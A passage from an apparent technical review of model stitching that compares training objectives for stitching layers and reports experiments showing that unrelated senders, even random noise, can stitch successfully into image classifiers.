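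Some of the failures may come from how the stitching layer is trained. According to *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024), training it on the task loss was prone to fail when the activations of the two layers differed greatly in mean and variance. Training it to match the original activations avoided this problem. Layers at very different depths are likely to have such mismatched activations.

Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, set out to find how far the technique can go, including joins from very low layers to very high ones and between different architectures. Traft made three changes to the stitching layer:

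- It resizes the sender's grid by interpolation, so the two grids no longer have to match.
- It applies a more complex, nonlinear transformation.
- It uses a bottleneck to save computation, squeezing the activations into fewer channels before expanding them again. Going from 512 channels to 512 through a bottleneck of 64, for example, takes 65,536 weights instead of 262,144.

With these changes, Traft joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer that compares patches of an image within small windows. The stitched network was nearly as accurate on ImageNet as the original models. This suggests that stitching very different networks can fail because the stitching layer isn't flexible enough, as may have happened with Lenc and Vedaldi's affine stitches from VGG16 to ResNet-50.

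The same flexibility makes success harder to interpret, because the stitching layer may carry out the skipped computation itself. This isn't a problem for Traft's intended uses, which include searching for new architectures and transfer learning. But a nonlinear stitch would need a control, such as the same stitching layer trained on a random sender, to be evidence that a low layer and a high layer have compatible representations.

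## Matching activations or minimising task loss

The stitching layer's training objective can affect the result as much as the layer's flexibility. Direct matching trains the layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations, while task loss matching trains it only on the final outputs, so the two can lead to different maps even when a perfect match is available.

### Why task training can leave a perfect match

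Suppose the receiver's later layers take a single score $z$ and give the first of two classes the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The receiver's own early layers produce +1 for every image in the first class and −1 for every image in the second. If $y$ is +1 or −1 according to the correct class, the cross-entropy loss on an image is

$$\log(1 + e^{-yz}),$$

which equals $\log(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.313$ for every image. Now stitch this receiver to itself. The identity map reproduces every score exactly, but a map that multiplies scores by 10 cuts the loss to $\log(1+e^{-10})$, about 0.00005. Accuracy is 100% either way. The later layers, however, now take in scores of +10 and −10, which the early layers never produced. Multiplying by 20 lowers the loss further, so the identity is not the optimum.

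Misclassified images limit this effect. If a share $p$ of the scores has the wrong sign, the best multiplier is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 2.9 when $p$ is 5%. The identity, a multiplier of 1, is best only when $p$ is about 27%. Networks usually misclassify a much smaller share of their training images, and the stitching layer normally trains on the same images.

Using the receiver's own outputs as the correct answers removes this incentive, because cross-entropy against fixed probabilities is lowest when the network reproduces them. But this loss still constrains only the outputs. In the two-unit example from the first section, where the output is the difference between the units, a map could add 100 to both units without changing the loss.

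Accuracy cannot reveal the rescaling, so Athanasiadis and colleagues, in their work on invariance-aware stitching, measure how well the class probabilities agree. They take the dot product of the receiver's probability vector and the stitched network's, then divide it by the larger of the dot products of each vector with itself. In the example above, multiplying scores by 10 lowers this agreement from 100% to 73%. The measure would not detect the shift of both units by 100.

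### CKA falls as the stitched network improves

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues had already observed that task training moved the stitching layer's output away from the receiver's activations. They stitched pairs of ten-layer convolutional networks after the third layer, initialised the stitching layer with the least-squares solution, and tracked several similarity measures during training. The stitched network's cross-entropy fell, and so did the CKA between the stitching layer's output and the receiver's activations.

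The quality of the least-squares fit also fell. With the sender's activations in $A$, the receiver's in $B$ and the stitching matrix $M$, the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|AM - B\|_F^2}{\|B\|_F^2}.$$

$R^2$ had to fall, since training began at the matrix that maximises it. The fall in CKA is more informative because CKA is unaffected by uniform scaling, so multiplying every activation by 10 could not have caused it. Training must have changed how the images' activations lie relative to one another.

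In their self-stitching experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues lowered CKA below 0.7 with accuracy almost unchanged, which shows how far activations can differ from the receiver's own with little effect on accuracy. They did this by adding the CKA value to the loss with a weight of 0.1 and training for two epochs. They present both results as a warning that similarity indices do not necessarily predict task performance. The results also support the converse warning that good task performance does not show that the stitching layer has reproduced the receiver's activations.

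### Layers that fail to match themselves

Balogh and Jelasity tested this converse. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on ten-class image classification, using CIFAR-10 for the ResNets and synthetic CIFAR-10-style images for the transformers. They then stitched every block to every other block, within each network and between networks. They initialised each stitching layer by direct matching on 100 images, then trained it for 30 epochs with task loss matching.

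A sensible similarity measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. When two networks differ only in their random initialisation, it should arguably also rate a layer in one as most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. The table shows how often each measure did so. PWCCA is based on correlations between weighted sums of units, and Procrustes distance is the error that remains after the best orthogonal map. Direct matching appears twice because one can score it by the stitched network's accuracy or by how closely the activations fit.

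| Measure | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, between networks | Transformer, between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by fit | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
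| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |

The failures of task loss matching within a single network are surprising. Training started from the direct matching solution, which is the identity when a layer is matched to itself. It therefore began at a perfect match, yet some other layer still scored higher after training.

Direct matching's 100% is weak evidence in its favour, since any layer can reproduce itself without error. Comparing different networks is a harder test, and on it direct matching clearly beats task loss matching for ResNets. For transformers, the accuracy-based version of direct matching barely beats guessing among twelve blocks, which would succeed 8.33% of the time. Even CKA finds the corresponding block only about a third of the time. Neighbouring transformer blocks may be too similar to tell apart, in which case this test provides little evidence about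 which measure is better.

### Detecting out-of-distribution activations

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task training succeeds by producing out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those the receiver's own early layers produce. To check, they trained a separate detector network for every layer they stitched into.

Each detector first learned to classify images from the receiver's own activations at that layer. If $z_c(a)$ is the detector's raw score for class $c$ when it receives the activations $a$, their energy is

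$$E(a) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c(a)}.$$

A high score for any class makes the energy low. In further training, the detector learned to give energies below −25 to activations from familiar images and above −7 to activations from unrelated images. The researchers then fed it activations from the stitching layer and used the AUROC to measure how well energy separated these from the receiver's own (native) activations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen native one. A value of 0.5 means the detector separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them completely.

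After task loss matching, most stitched activations were out-of-distribution, and the AUROC was often close to 1 even though the stitched networks had excellent accuracy. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. In the transformers, and near the end of the ResNets, even corresponding layers often gave out-of-distribution activations. Some layers stitched to themselves also did, even though training had started from the identity.

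Direct matching behaved differently. Where it gave high accuracy, the activations looked normal to the detector, and where they looked abnormal, accuracy was low.

These results support the hacking hypothesis of Hernandez and colleagues. The detectors never saw stitched activations during training, so they could not have learned to recognise an irrelevant trace of the stitching layer. A low AUROC is weaker evidence, because a detector can miss an anomaly that differs from its training examples.

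The change in grid size between distant ResNet layers might have explained the anomalies, so Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet in which every layer has the same grid size. Task loss matching could still join distant layers, and the activations were still out-of-distribution. Balogh and Jelasity also stitched ImageNet-trained transformers, which also keep a constant size across layers. Five epochs of task training were enough to give distant layers high scores, so the anomaly is not confined to small images with ten classes.

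### When unfamiliar activations matter

A high AUROC shows that two sets of activations are distinguishable, but not that the difference affects the computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) examines this problem in a related setting. Interpretability researchers often overwrite part of a network's activations to learn what that part encodes, which can also produce activations the network would never produce on its own.

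Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to that input has no effect on later computation. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing its size has no effect either. Multiplying the scores by 10 in the example above is also harmless if only the receiver's choice of class matters.

Other departures activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three ReLU units that assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. The third unit is zero for every natural input. They then take a class B input and add the average difference between the two classes' activations to its own, a common way to turn a B into an A. The network switches to A as intended, but in one of the two cases only because the third unit, which no real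 A activates, rises to 0.5.

A stitched network could give correct answers by an unusual route through the receiver. This may be acceptable if the question is only whether the receiver can use the sender's features, but it is a serious problem for the claim that the two networks represent images in the same way. An energy detector cannot distinguish an unusual route from the receiver's normal one. One could instead record which ReLU units become active only in the stitched network, a check that Grant and colleagues suggest for their own setting.

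### How well does direct matching measure similarity?

Balogh and Jelasity used two tests that Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt devised in 2021 to see whether direct matching should replace task loss matching. Both tests use the accuracy of a linear probe, written $F(A)$ for a representation $A$, to measure what the representation can do. With the most accurate representation under this measure as the reference $A$, they checked whether other representations $B$ that seem further from $A$ also have a larger gap $|F(A) - F(B)|$.

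The sensitivity test creates the alternatives by reducing the rank of one layer's activations step by step. This destroys information, which a good measure should detect. The specificity test compares all the layers of several networks with different random starts, and a good measure should be unaffected by differences that come only from the random start. The table gives the range of Spearman rank correlations across six combinations of three datasets and two architectures, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

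| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, by fit | 0.75 to 0.91 | not significant to 0.98 |
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | not significant to 0.99 |

Direct matching scored by accuracy is the most consistent, but it has an advantage because the stitched network's accuracy and the probe's accuracy both measure how well a classifier can use the activations. Direct matching scored by fit lacks this advantage and is unreliable in the specificity test. Balogh and Jelasity left task loss matching out of these two tests, so the evidence against that method comes only from layer identification and the detectors.

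Direct matching also has trouble with harder tasks. On ImageNet, especially with transformers, it gave very low similarity between late layers of the same network. The researchers suggest that these small networks may have brittle representations for such a difficult task, and say the result needs further study. They tested only image classifiers, and say they don't know how the problems depend on the complexity of the task or model. A larger study would take a lot of computation, since this one required about 40,000 stitching layers and over 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

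### Can task loss matching show a lack of similarity?

Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar. Task training can use any map in the permitted family, including the one that direct matching would find, so if task loss matching fails, the stricter test of direct matching should fail too.

That holds only if training finds a good map, which it doesn't always do. When Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 at layer 2, task loss matching reached only 25.1% accuracy on satellite images, while direct matching with the same kind of stitching layer reached 49.4%, using a linear classifier on the final features. Task training that started from the directly matched layer still ended at only 33.1%. A failed task-trained stitch is therefore good evidence of dissimilarity only when other ways of fitting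 the layer also fail.

### What direct matching misses

Direct matching measures every error by its size, regardless of how it affects the receiver's output. In the two-unit example, the receiver's own activations are $(1, 6)$ and its output is the difference, 5. A stitching layer that produces $(2, 7)$ and one that produces $(2, 5)$ are equally far from the target, but the first gives the right output and the second gives 3. A rank-limited map fitted this way can also keep a high-variance direction that the receiver ignores, as in the earlier rank-1 example. Csiszárik and colleagues describe least squares as "ignorant of the decision boundaries" in a network.

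Direct matching can perform much worse than task loss matching. In one experiment, an Inception network trained on ImageNet was stitched into one trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. At one middle layer, direct matching reached 93.45% of the receiver's accuracy and task loss matching reached 98.42%. Always giving the more common answer for each attribute would reach 87.63%. Direct matching therefore recovered less than half of the gap between that baseline and the receiver's accuracy, while task loss matching recovered 87% of it.

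Accuracy alone cannot show whether this gap arose because direct matching failed to pass on features that the receiver normally uses, or because task training found an abnormal way to reach the right answer.

Mai and colleagues provide clearer evidence that direct matching can miss a better map that fits about equally well at the cut. In their large models, direct matching reduced the average distance at the cut to about 0.001, but the final features remained much further from the receiver's, especially for early cuts. The frozen layers had apparently amplified the small errors. Training the stitching layer to match the final features instead made the final distance much smaller while keeping the distance at the cut similarly low.

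One remedy is to give more weight to errors that affect the receiver's output more. Csiszárik and colleagues tried weighting each activation by the gradient of the receiver's output, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that activation affects the output. This did not consistently help, perhaps because stitching errors are not tiny. Weighting each error by the size of the receiver's activation worked significantly better. Their networks apply ReLU immediately after the cut, which turns negative activations into zero, so mistaking −1 for −5 has no effect, while mistaking 1 for 5 changes the next layer's input.

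### Functional latent alignment

A middle way is to let the receiver's own layers determine which errors matter. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, the first version of their paper on invariance-aware stitching, train the stitching layer to match the receiver's activations at the cut and at later layers too. Let $a_l(x)$ be the receiver's own activations at layer $l$, and $\hat a_l(x)$ the stitched network's activations at the same layer. For a cut at layer $j$ of a receiver with $k$ layers, the objective is

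$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l \, \frac{\|\hat a_l(x) - a_l(x)\|_F}{\|a_l(x)\|_F}.$$

The weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are normally equal. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations prevents layers with large values from dominating. The term for $l = j$ is direct matching up to scale, and the other terms penalise errors that the receiver's layers carry forward or amplify. The calculation uses no labels. The sum stops just before the output layer so that the stitching layer cannot learn to exploit quirks in the final decision.

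Athanasiadis and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons put direct matching at a disadvantage. Balogh and Jelasity had fitted it on only 100 images, and the normalising layers still used averages collected before stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues fit direct matching on the full training set and let those averages update. This makes the comparison between objectives fairer, though it slightly relaxes the rule that only the stitching layer may change.

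### Training on misleading data

There is no ground truth for how similar two networks are, so Athanasiadis and colleagues changed the stitching layer's training data in ways that should expose a false match.

In one experiment, two ordinary networks were stitched together, each with about 94% accuracy on normal images and 0% under attack. When the stitching layer was trained only on attacked images, task loss matching gave the stitched network some accuracy under attack but reduced its accuracy on normal images. Neither original network was robust, so the apparent robustness must have come from the stitching layer. Direct matching and functional latent alignment gave robustness above zero only when at least one of the original networks was robust.

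In one experiment, each training image carried a small marker, either a square whose colour indicated the class or a patch of noise whose position did. Neither network had been trained on images with such markers. Task-trained stitching layers learned to use the markers and did worse on clean images, while layers trained by the two activation-matching methods kept their accuracy on them. However, when the sender came from a different task and the cut was late, the activation-matching layers also used the position of the noise.

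**Missing classes.** The stitching layer was trained on images from only some of the ten classes and tested on all of them. If the training images are all aeroplanes, task loss matching can succeed in training by making the receiver answer "aeroplane" every time. When the sender came from a different task, functional latent alignment performed best. When both networks had learned the same task, it beat direct matching only in the single-class case, and task loss matching with true labels was consistently the worst.

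These tests show that labels make it easier for the stitching layer to create a false match, but removing them does not prevent one. In the 2026 revision, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the stitching layer could exploit unfamiliar markers under every objective, including direct matching. Direct matching allows this because the receiver's activations for a cat differ from those for a ship. If all the cats in the training set carry a red pixel, a stitching layer can use the sender's response to red to predict the receiver's response to cats.

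The revision no longer recommends functional latent alignment as the best method overall. It describes output-based objectives as potentially too forgiving and direct matching as potentially too strict, and finds no method clearly best across architectures. Functional latent alignment generally gave higher similarity than direct matching. In transformers, matching the receiver's output probabilities generally gave the highest similarity, but it also relied more on the markers.

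### The return of the triangle

Results from functional latent alignment also complicate Balogh and Jelasity's account of distant layers. When Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched every layer to every other, they again found that late layers could feed early ones but not the reverse. The pattern grew stronger as they included more of the receiver's later layers in the objective. They concluded that the asymmetry is a property of the networks, since it appeared without any labels. Averaging the two directions' scores was enough to identify each layer correctly in self-stitching, which supports Almudévar and Ortega's case for testing both directions.

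Late-to-early stitching evidently works without labels. But this doesn't show that the activations at the cut are normal, because better matches at later layers can offset a poor match there in the objective. Athanasiadis and colleagues report no out-of-distribution test of these stitches. Running an out-of-distribution detector at the cut and at each later layer would show whether the receiver gets normal early activations or abnormal ones that its own layers gradually make normal.

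## Stitching networks that rely on different information

Bansal and colleagues assumed that networks with very different internals would fail to stitch. Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by training networks to rely on different patterns in the input, and found that the networks still stitched together. Smith and Marcu had already argued in a workshop forerunner, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2024), that two networks can make the same predictions while representing very different information.

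In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues use "information" to mean patterns in the input. By this definition, a network that identifies birds by song uses different information from one that identifies them by appearance. Two networks that classify photographs of birds also use different information if one relies on shape and the other on plumage. These differences matter because networks often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. The researchers hoped that comparing information could contribute to "soft guarantees of safe, fair, or robust AI", but a test that can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature is a poor basis for such guarantees.

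### Colour and digit shape

The main experiments use MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds added. In the correlated version, each digit has its own background colour, so either colour or shape is enough to identify the digit. Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on variants of the dataset that controlled which pattern each network could use. They then fitted and tested stitching layers on correlated images, using the same kind of 1×1 convolution as Bansal and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on these images, averaged over five random starts, with the networks cut before the first residual block.

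| Network | What it learned from | Alone | As sender to the digit network | As receiver from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digits, each on its own colour | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | Digits on random colours, labelled by digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | Digits on random colours, labelled by colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-only | Plain colours, no digits | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

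They counted two networks as compatible at a cut if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone. By this standard, every sender was compatible with the digit network at all five cuts they tried, from the first residual block to the final classifier. Even the early layers of the colour-only network, which was trained without digits, could replace those of a network that had learned to ignore colour.

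The receiver processed some of these senders differently. Smith and colleagues measured the rank of the activations after the receiver's first layer by counting the independent directions whose variance was at least a thousandth of the largest. At the second and third blocks, the rank clearly differed between the digit sender and the correlated sender, although both passed the accuracy test.

This experiment does not show whether the stitched network used colour or shape. Correlated images contain both, and a sender trained on colour may still transmit the outline of a digit. This is especially likely at the first cut, where the sender contributes only a convolution and a pooling step. Testing the stitched network on images whose colour and digit disagree would settle the question.

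### Removing the digits, then the sender

Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images to exclude leaked shape information. They stitched the colour-only sender into a network trained on ordinary greyscale digits, and fitted and tested the stitching layer on plain colours. The stitched network had to output a different digit for each colour. It reached 100% accuracy at every cut, while the receiver's own accuracy on greyscale digits was 99.0%.

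The two percentages come from different tasks, and ten plain colours are much easier to tell apart than handwriting. An untrained sender also reached 100% at every cut, as did the digit network when it served as its own sender. A linear classifier could separate the colours perfectly using an untrained ResNet-18's activations at any depth. The result is therefore weak evidence about the colour-only sender, but it does show that layers trained only on digits can sort colours once a stitching layer has put the colours in a suitable form.

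Next they removed the sender. For each of ten classes they drew a random vector of the size that the receiver expects at the cut, then made 6,000 training examples by adding random noise to it. Before the second block of ResNet-18, each vector has 64 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 3,136 numbers. They drew the numbers between 0 and 1 and used noise of size 0.1. Two class centres typically lie about $\sqrt{3136/6} \approx 23$ apart, while the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of at most about 0.1, so the clusters are extremely well separated even though they are meaningless. The digit network classified them at least as accurately as it classified images.

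When Smith and colleagues increased the noise from size 0.5 to size 1, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% for a stitch before the third block of a greyscale digit network. The intact network scored about 98% on images. The stitching penalty for pure noise can therefore be negative, zero or positive, depending on how tightly the noise clusters.

### Why tight clusters are enough

The cluster argument already given for late-to-early stitches can be made precise, and it then shows why the origin of the clusters doesn't matter. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and the sender's activations for class $k$ all lie within a distance $r$ of a centre $c_k$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. For each class, choose a vector $v_k$ such that the receiver outputs class $k$ for everything within a distance $\rho$ of it. We want an affine map $T(a) = Ma + b$ with $T(c_k) = v_k$ for every class. Add a 1 to the end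 of each centre, and write the centres and targets as columns:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} c_1 & \cdots & c_K \\ 1 & \cdots & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} v_1 & \cdots & v_K \end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition becomes $(M \;\; b)\,C = V$. If the columns of $C$ are linearly independent, which is what it means for the centres to be affinely independent, then $C^{\dagger}C$ is the identity matrix and

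$$(M \;\; b) = V C^{\dagger}$$

is an exact solution. This requires $K \le d + 1$, and randomly placed centres then almost always satisfy it. For any activation $a$ in cluster $k$,

$$\|T(a) - v_k\| = \|M(a - c_k)\| \le \|M\|\, r,$$

where $\|M\|$ is the largest factor by which $M$ stretches a vector. The stitched network is right on every input if $\|M\|\,r < \rho$. If two centres are close together and their targets far apart, $M$ has to stretch a lot, so the clusters must be tight relative to the gaps between them.

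The calculation doesn't depend on what produced the clusters or on which target goes with which centre. For example, suppose the three centres are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the receiver uses the same three points for classes 1, 2 and 3. The map $T(a, b) = (1 - a - b,\ a)$ sends the first centre to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so it relabels every class without error.

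The argument is exact when each image has one vector and the stitching layer is an unrestricted affine map. This is true just before the final classifier, where ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for ten classes. The argument is only suggestive earlier in a convolutional network, because a 1×1 convolution applies the same matrix at every position. With ten classes on a 7 × 7 grid, the layer would have to send 490 vectors to arbitrary targets, but an affine map on 64 channels can generally do this for at most 65 vectors. The stitch then works only if the receiver correctly classifies some of the grids the layer can produce.

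Plain colours are an easy case because, apart from effects at the border, their activations are the same at every position, so the 490 conditions shrink to ten. Noise on a large grid is harder. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise into VGG19 networks near the input, on a 32 × 32 grid, the results for receivers trained on colours varied widely. On the network that did worst, repeated attempts gave between 40% and 80%. Smith and colleagues suggest that the larger grid or VGG19's lack of shortcut connections may be responsible.

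### Photographs, birdsong and noise

To support the controlled experiments, Smith and colleagues then used ResNet-50 networks and harder data. One receiver was trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a sound change over time. Another was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures that push a network to rely on shape. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the sender's task for each position of the cut.

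| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

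The last column shows the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it shows the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is higher than the network's 56.2% accuracy on stylized ones.

With noise in 1,000 clusters, stitching failed at the first two cuts and succeeded at all the later ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might make the early cuts work, since they trained every stitching layer for 20 epochs without tuning. The number of channels may be another obstacle, because a standard ResNet-50 has only 64 before its first block, too few for an affine map to place 1,000 cluster centres freely. Consistent with this, stitching was easier with fewer clusters, and with two clusters the stitched network reached 100% within one epoch.

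In the birdsong stitch, the stitching layer learned to assign photographs from ten ImageNet classes to the ten bird species. The stitch passed only at the last cut. At that cut, only the birdsong network's final affine layer remains, so the stitched network amounts to a linear classifier on ImageNet features. Its success is unsurprising and reveals almost nothing about how the birdsong network processes sound. The result still fairly illustrates the thesis, because a successful stitch is usually taken to mean that the two representations are similar.

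ImageNet features worked well in the Stylized network from the third block onwards, but Stylized features failed in the ImageNet network at every cut. To pass, the stitched features had to reach 76.1% accuracy on stylized images, which was probably out of reach because the Stylized network itself classifies only 56.2% correctly. Smith and colleagues give this low starting accuracy as the likely reason for the failure. Every cut would have passed if they had used the ImageNet network's 7.2% accuracy on stylized images as the threshold, so the result in this row depends more on the choice of baseline than on the networks.

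### Shifted labels and redrawn digits

In the next experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a single greyscale digit network, stitched it back together, and trained the stitching layer with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the stitched network was as accurate on the shifted labels as the original was on the true ones. At early layers it was less accurate, although a colour-only network could sometimes make the shift perfectly even when stitched before the first block. Shifting the labels by other amounts gave similar results.

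The network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet the stitching layer could make it classify one as the other. This is the three-cluster example on real data, and it avoids any argument about how different two networks are. However, the experimenter has to train the stitching layer to produce the wrong answer, which nobody does in an ordinary comparison.

Stitching can also succeed without classification. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short vector, here 128 numbers, and its decoder redraws the image from that vector. Smith and colleagues stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits. In one version, they paired each kind of clothing with a digit, such as bags with zeros, and trained the stitching layer to make the output resemble a random example of that digit. In the other, they matched the stitched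 vectors one-to-one with vectors from the digit encoder, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. Both versions produced recognisable digits from clothing, and an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs worked too. The first version's digits were blurrier, probably because its stitching layer averaged over many examples.

They judged these results by eye, and the second method moves vectors into the region that the decoder turns into digits, so its drawings are almost guaranteed to look like digits. The autoencoders therefore add more variety than strength to the evidence.

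Smith and colleagues conclude that most of their stitches worked because the representations were well clustered. They argue that the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, does not explain these results, because random noise is not a model of anything.

### How far the experiments depart from the original test

Bansal and colleagues stitched networks on a task that the receiver had learned. Many of the stitches above use a task the receiver never learned, such as sorting colours with a digit network. Smith and colleagues answer that they had to change the task to rule out leaked information, and that their first experiment, on correlated images, stays close to the original setting. Both points are true, but that first experiment allows shape information to leak, so none of these experiments both keeps to the original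 task and prevents leaks.

A related difficulty is that untrained senders, on correlated images, stitched into the digit network with higher accuracy than the digit network had alone. They even did better than the digit network's own early layers did when stitched back in. Bansal and colleagues' control would have shown that the set-up could not distinguish trained features from random ones. Smith and colleagues reply that the control was never a condition for using the method, and that colours stay clustered as they pass through random filters. The reply supports their explanation, but it also suggests that the control should be a condition, at least for tasks as easy as these.

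Stitching connectivity requires a low penalty at every layer, so the ImageNet-sized pairs that failed at early layers would not count as stitching-connected. The colour and digit networks did pass at every cut Smith and colleagues tried. They consider the early-layer failures irrelevant, because if networks with different information can sometimes be stitched, a successful stitch can't establish that two networks hold the same information. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how often such false matches occur between networks that people would want to compare.

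A more restricted stitching layer does not solve the problem either. With the mildest penalty on the absolute size of the layer's weights, stitching a network trained to name the background colour into a digit network still gave at least 99.9% accuracy at every cut. Under stronger penalties some of these stitches failed, but so did stitches from the colour network to itself.

### A marker in the corner of the evidence

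Athanasiadis and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to meeting both requirements. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. On images without the pixel, this network did only slightly better than chance, so it had learned little else it could use to classify them. The receiver had been trained on ordinary images and performed about equally well with or without the pixel. They then fitted the stitching layer on images with the pixel, so that both networks had the cues they relied on and the task was the one they had been trained on.

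In the deep layers, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the receiver's under every training objective, including direct matching. Results with other architectures and larger images were mostly similar, although direct matching often gave low similarity until the last layers. An untrained sender would still be a useful control, since a coloured pixel might also remain detectable after passing through random filters.

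Their invariance-aware method does separate the two networks. It fits the stitching layer on synthetic images that give almost the same sender activations as real ones. If the sender relies on the pixel, the synthetic counterpart of a cat photograph presumably needs to contain the right pixel but doesn't need to look like a cat. The receiver would then respond to it differently than it responds to cats, and a stitching layer trained to reproduce that response would be useless on real photographs. Agreement in this experiment fell quickly to chance. It fell less steeply for a sender trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR, and least steeply for one that differed from the receiver only in its random initialization.

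The method needs an objective that uses the receiver's own response, so it can't repair stitching layers trained on true labels. The version that matches output probabilities also failed a basic check on a large vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, where it didn't recover the trivial map between two identical networks. Since similarity has no ground truth, Athanasiadis and colleagues judge the method on cases where the answer is intuitively clear.

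### Shortcuts as a test of similarity measures

Planting a shortcut in the training data lets an experimenter know in advance which networks should rely on different information. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) uses this approach to test measures that compare activations. Its networks are trained with a shortcut that matches the true label at rates from 0% to 100%, with five random starts for each rate. After a check that the networks behaved differently when the shortcut became uninformative, the benchmark kept only the rates that gave clearly distinct groups. A good measure should rate networks within a group as more similar than networks from different groups.

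Geometric measures also have trouble with such cases. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks by how far apart each places the same pairs of inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) applied it to many pairs of small networks trained to compute known features. Networks that compute the same features should score as most similar, followed by those that share one feature. The scores did not follow this order closely, because some features account for much more of a representation's variance than others that the network also computes. Replacing stitching with a geometric score would therefore avoid stitching's errors but introduce different ones.

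### Ranking representations by stitching accuracy

Smith and colleagues also object to Bansal and colleagues' use of stitching to rank representations, because the rankings can contradict each other. In the first table, the colour-only sender raises the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, which would rank the colour-only representation above the digit representation. But the digit sender raises the colour-only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which would rank the digit representation higher.

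They say that the colour and correlated networks also produce contradictions at particular layers. The table shows no such contradiction at the first block, where the digit sender leaves the colour network at 100% and lowers the correlated network from 99.9% to 98.1%.

Stitching the digit network to itself raises its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. This adds no new features, so the stitching layer must be doing more than aligning two representations. Unlike the digit network, the layer was trained on correlated images, and it can adapt the network to them. This adaptation accounts for 1.7 of the 2.1 points that the colour-only sender appeared to add.

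The objection is weaker against Bansal and colleagues' experiment with different amounts of data, because one of their senders had trained on as many images as the receiver. The result for that sender roughly shows how much the stitching layer contributes by itself. Their ranking by width was also consistent, since the improvement occurred in only one direction.

A self-stitched receiver is a better baseline than an intact one because it has the same extra layer and additional training as a stitch between two models. The stitches that Mai and colleagues made between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 generally beat this baseline. When each model gains from being combined with the other, though, the accuracy of the combination still gives no reason to rank one representation above the other.

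## What follows from a successful stitch

Since a sender trained on colours, or even random noise, can stitch successfully into a digit network, a low stitching penalty is compatible with very different senders. Researchers have nevertheless used low penalties to support four conclusions:

1. The sender carries enough information for the task.
2. That information is in a form that a simple map can extract.
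3. The two representations hold the same information.
4. The two networks compute in the same way.

Only the claim that the sender carries enough information follows as it stands.

### Enough information for the task

The stitched network receives the input only through the sender's activations. The stitching layer has the same weights for every input, so it can't add anything about a particular image. If the stitched network does well on new images, the sender's activations must carry enough information for that level of performance.

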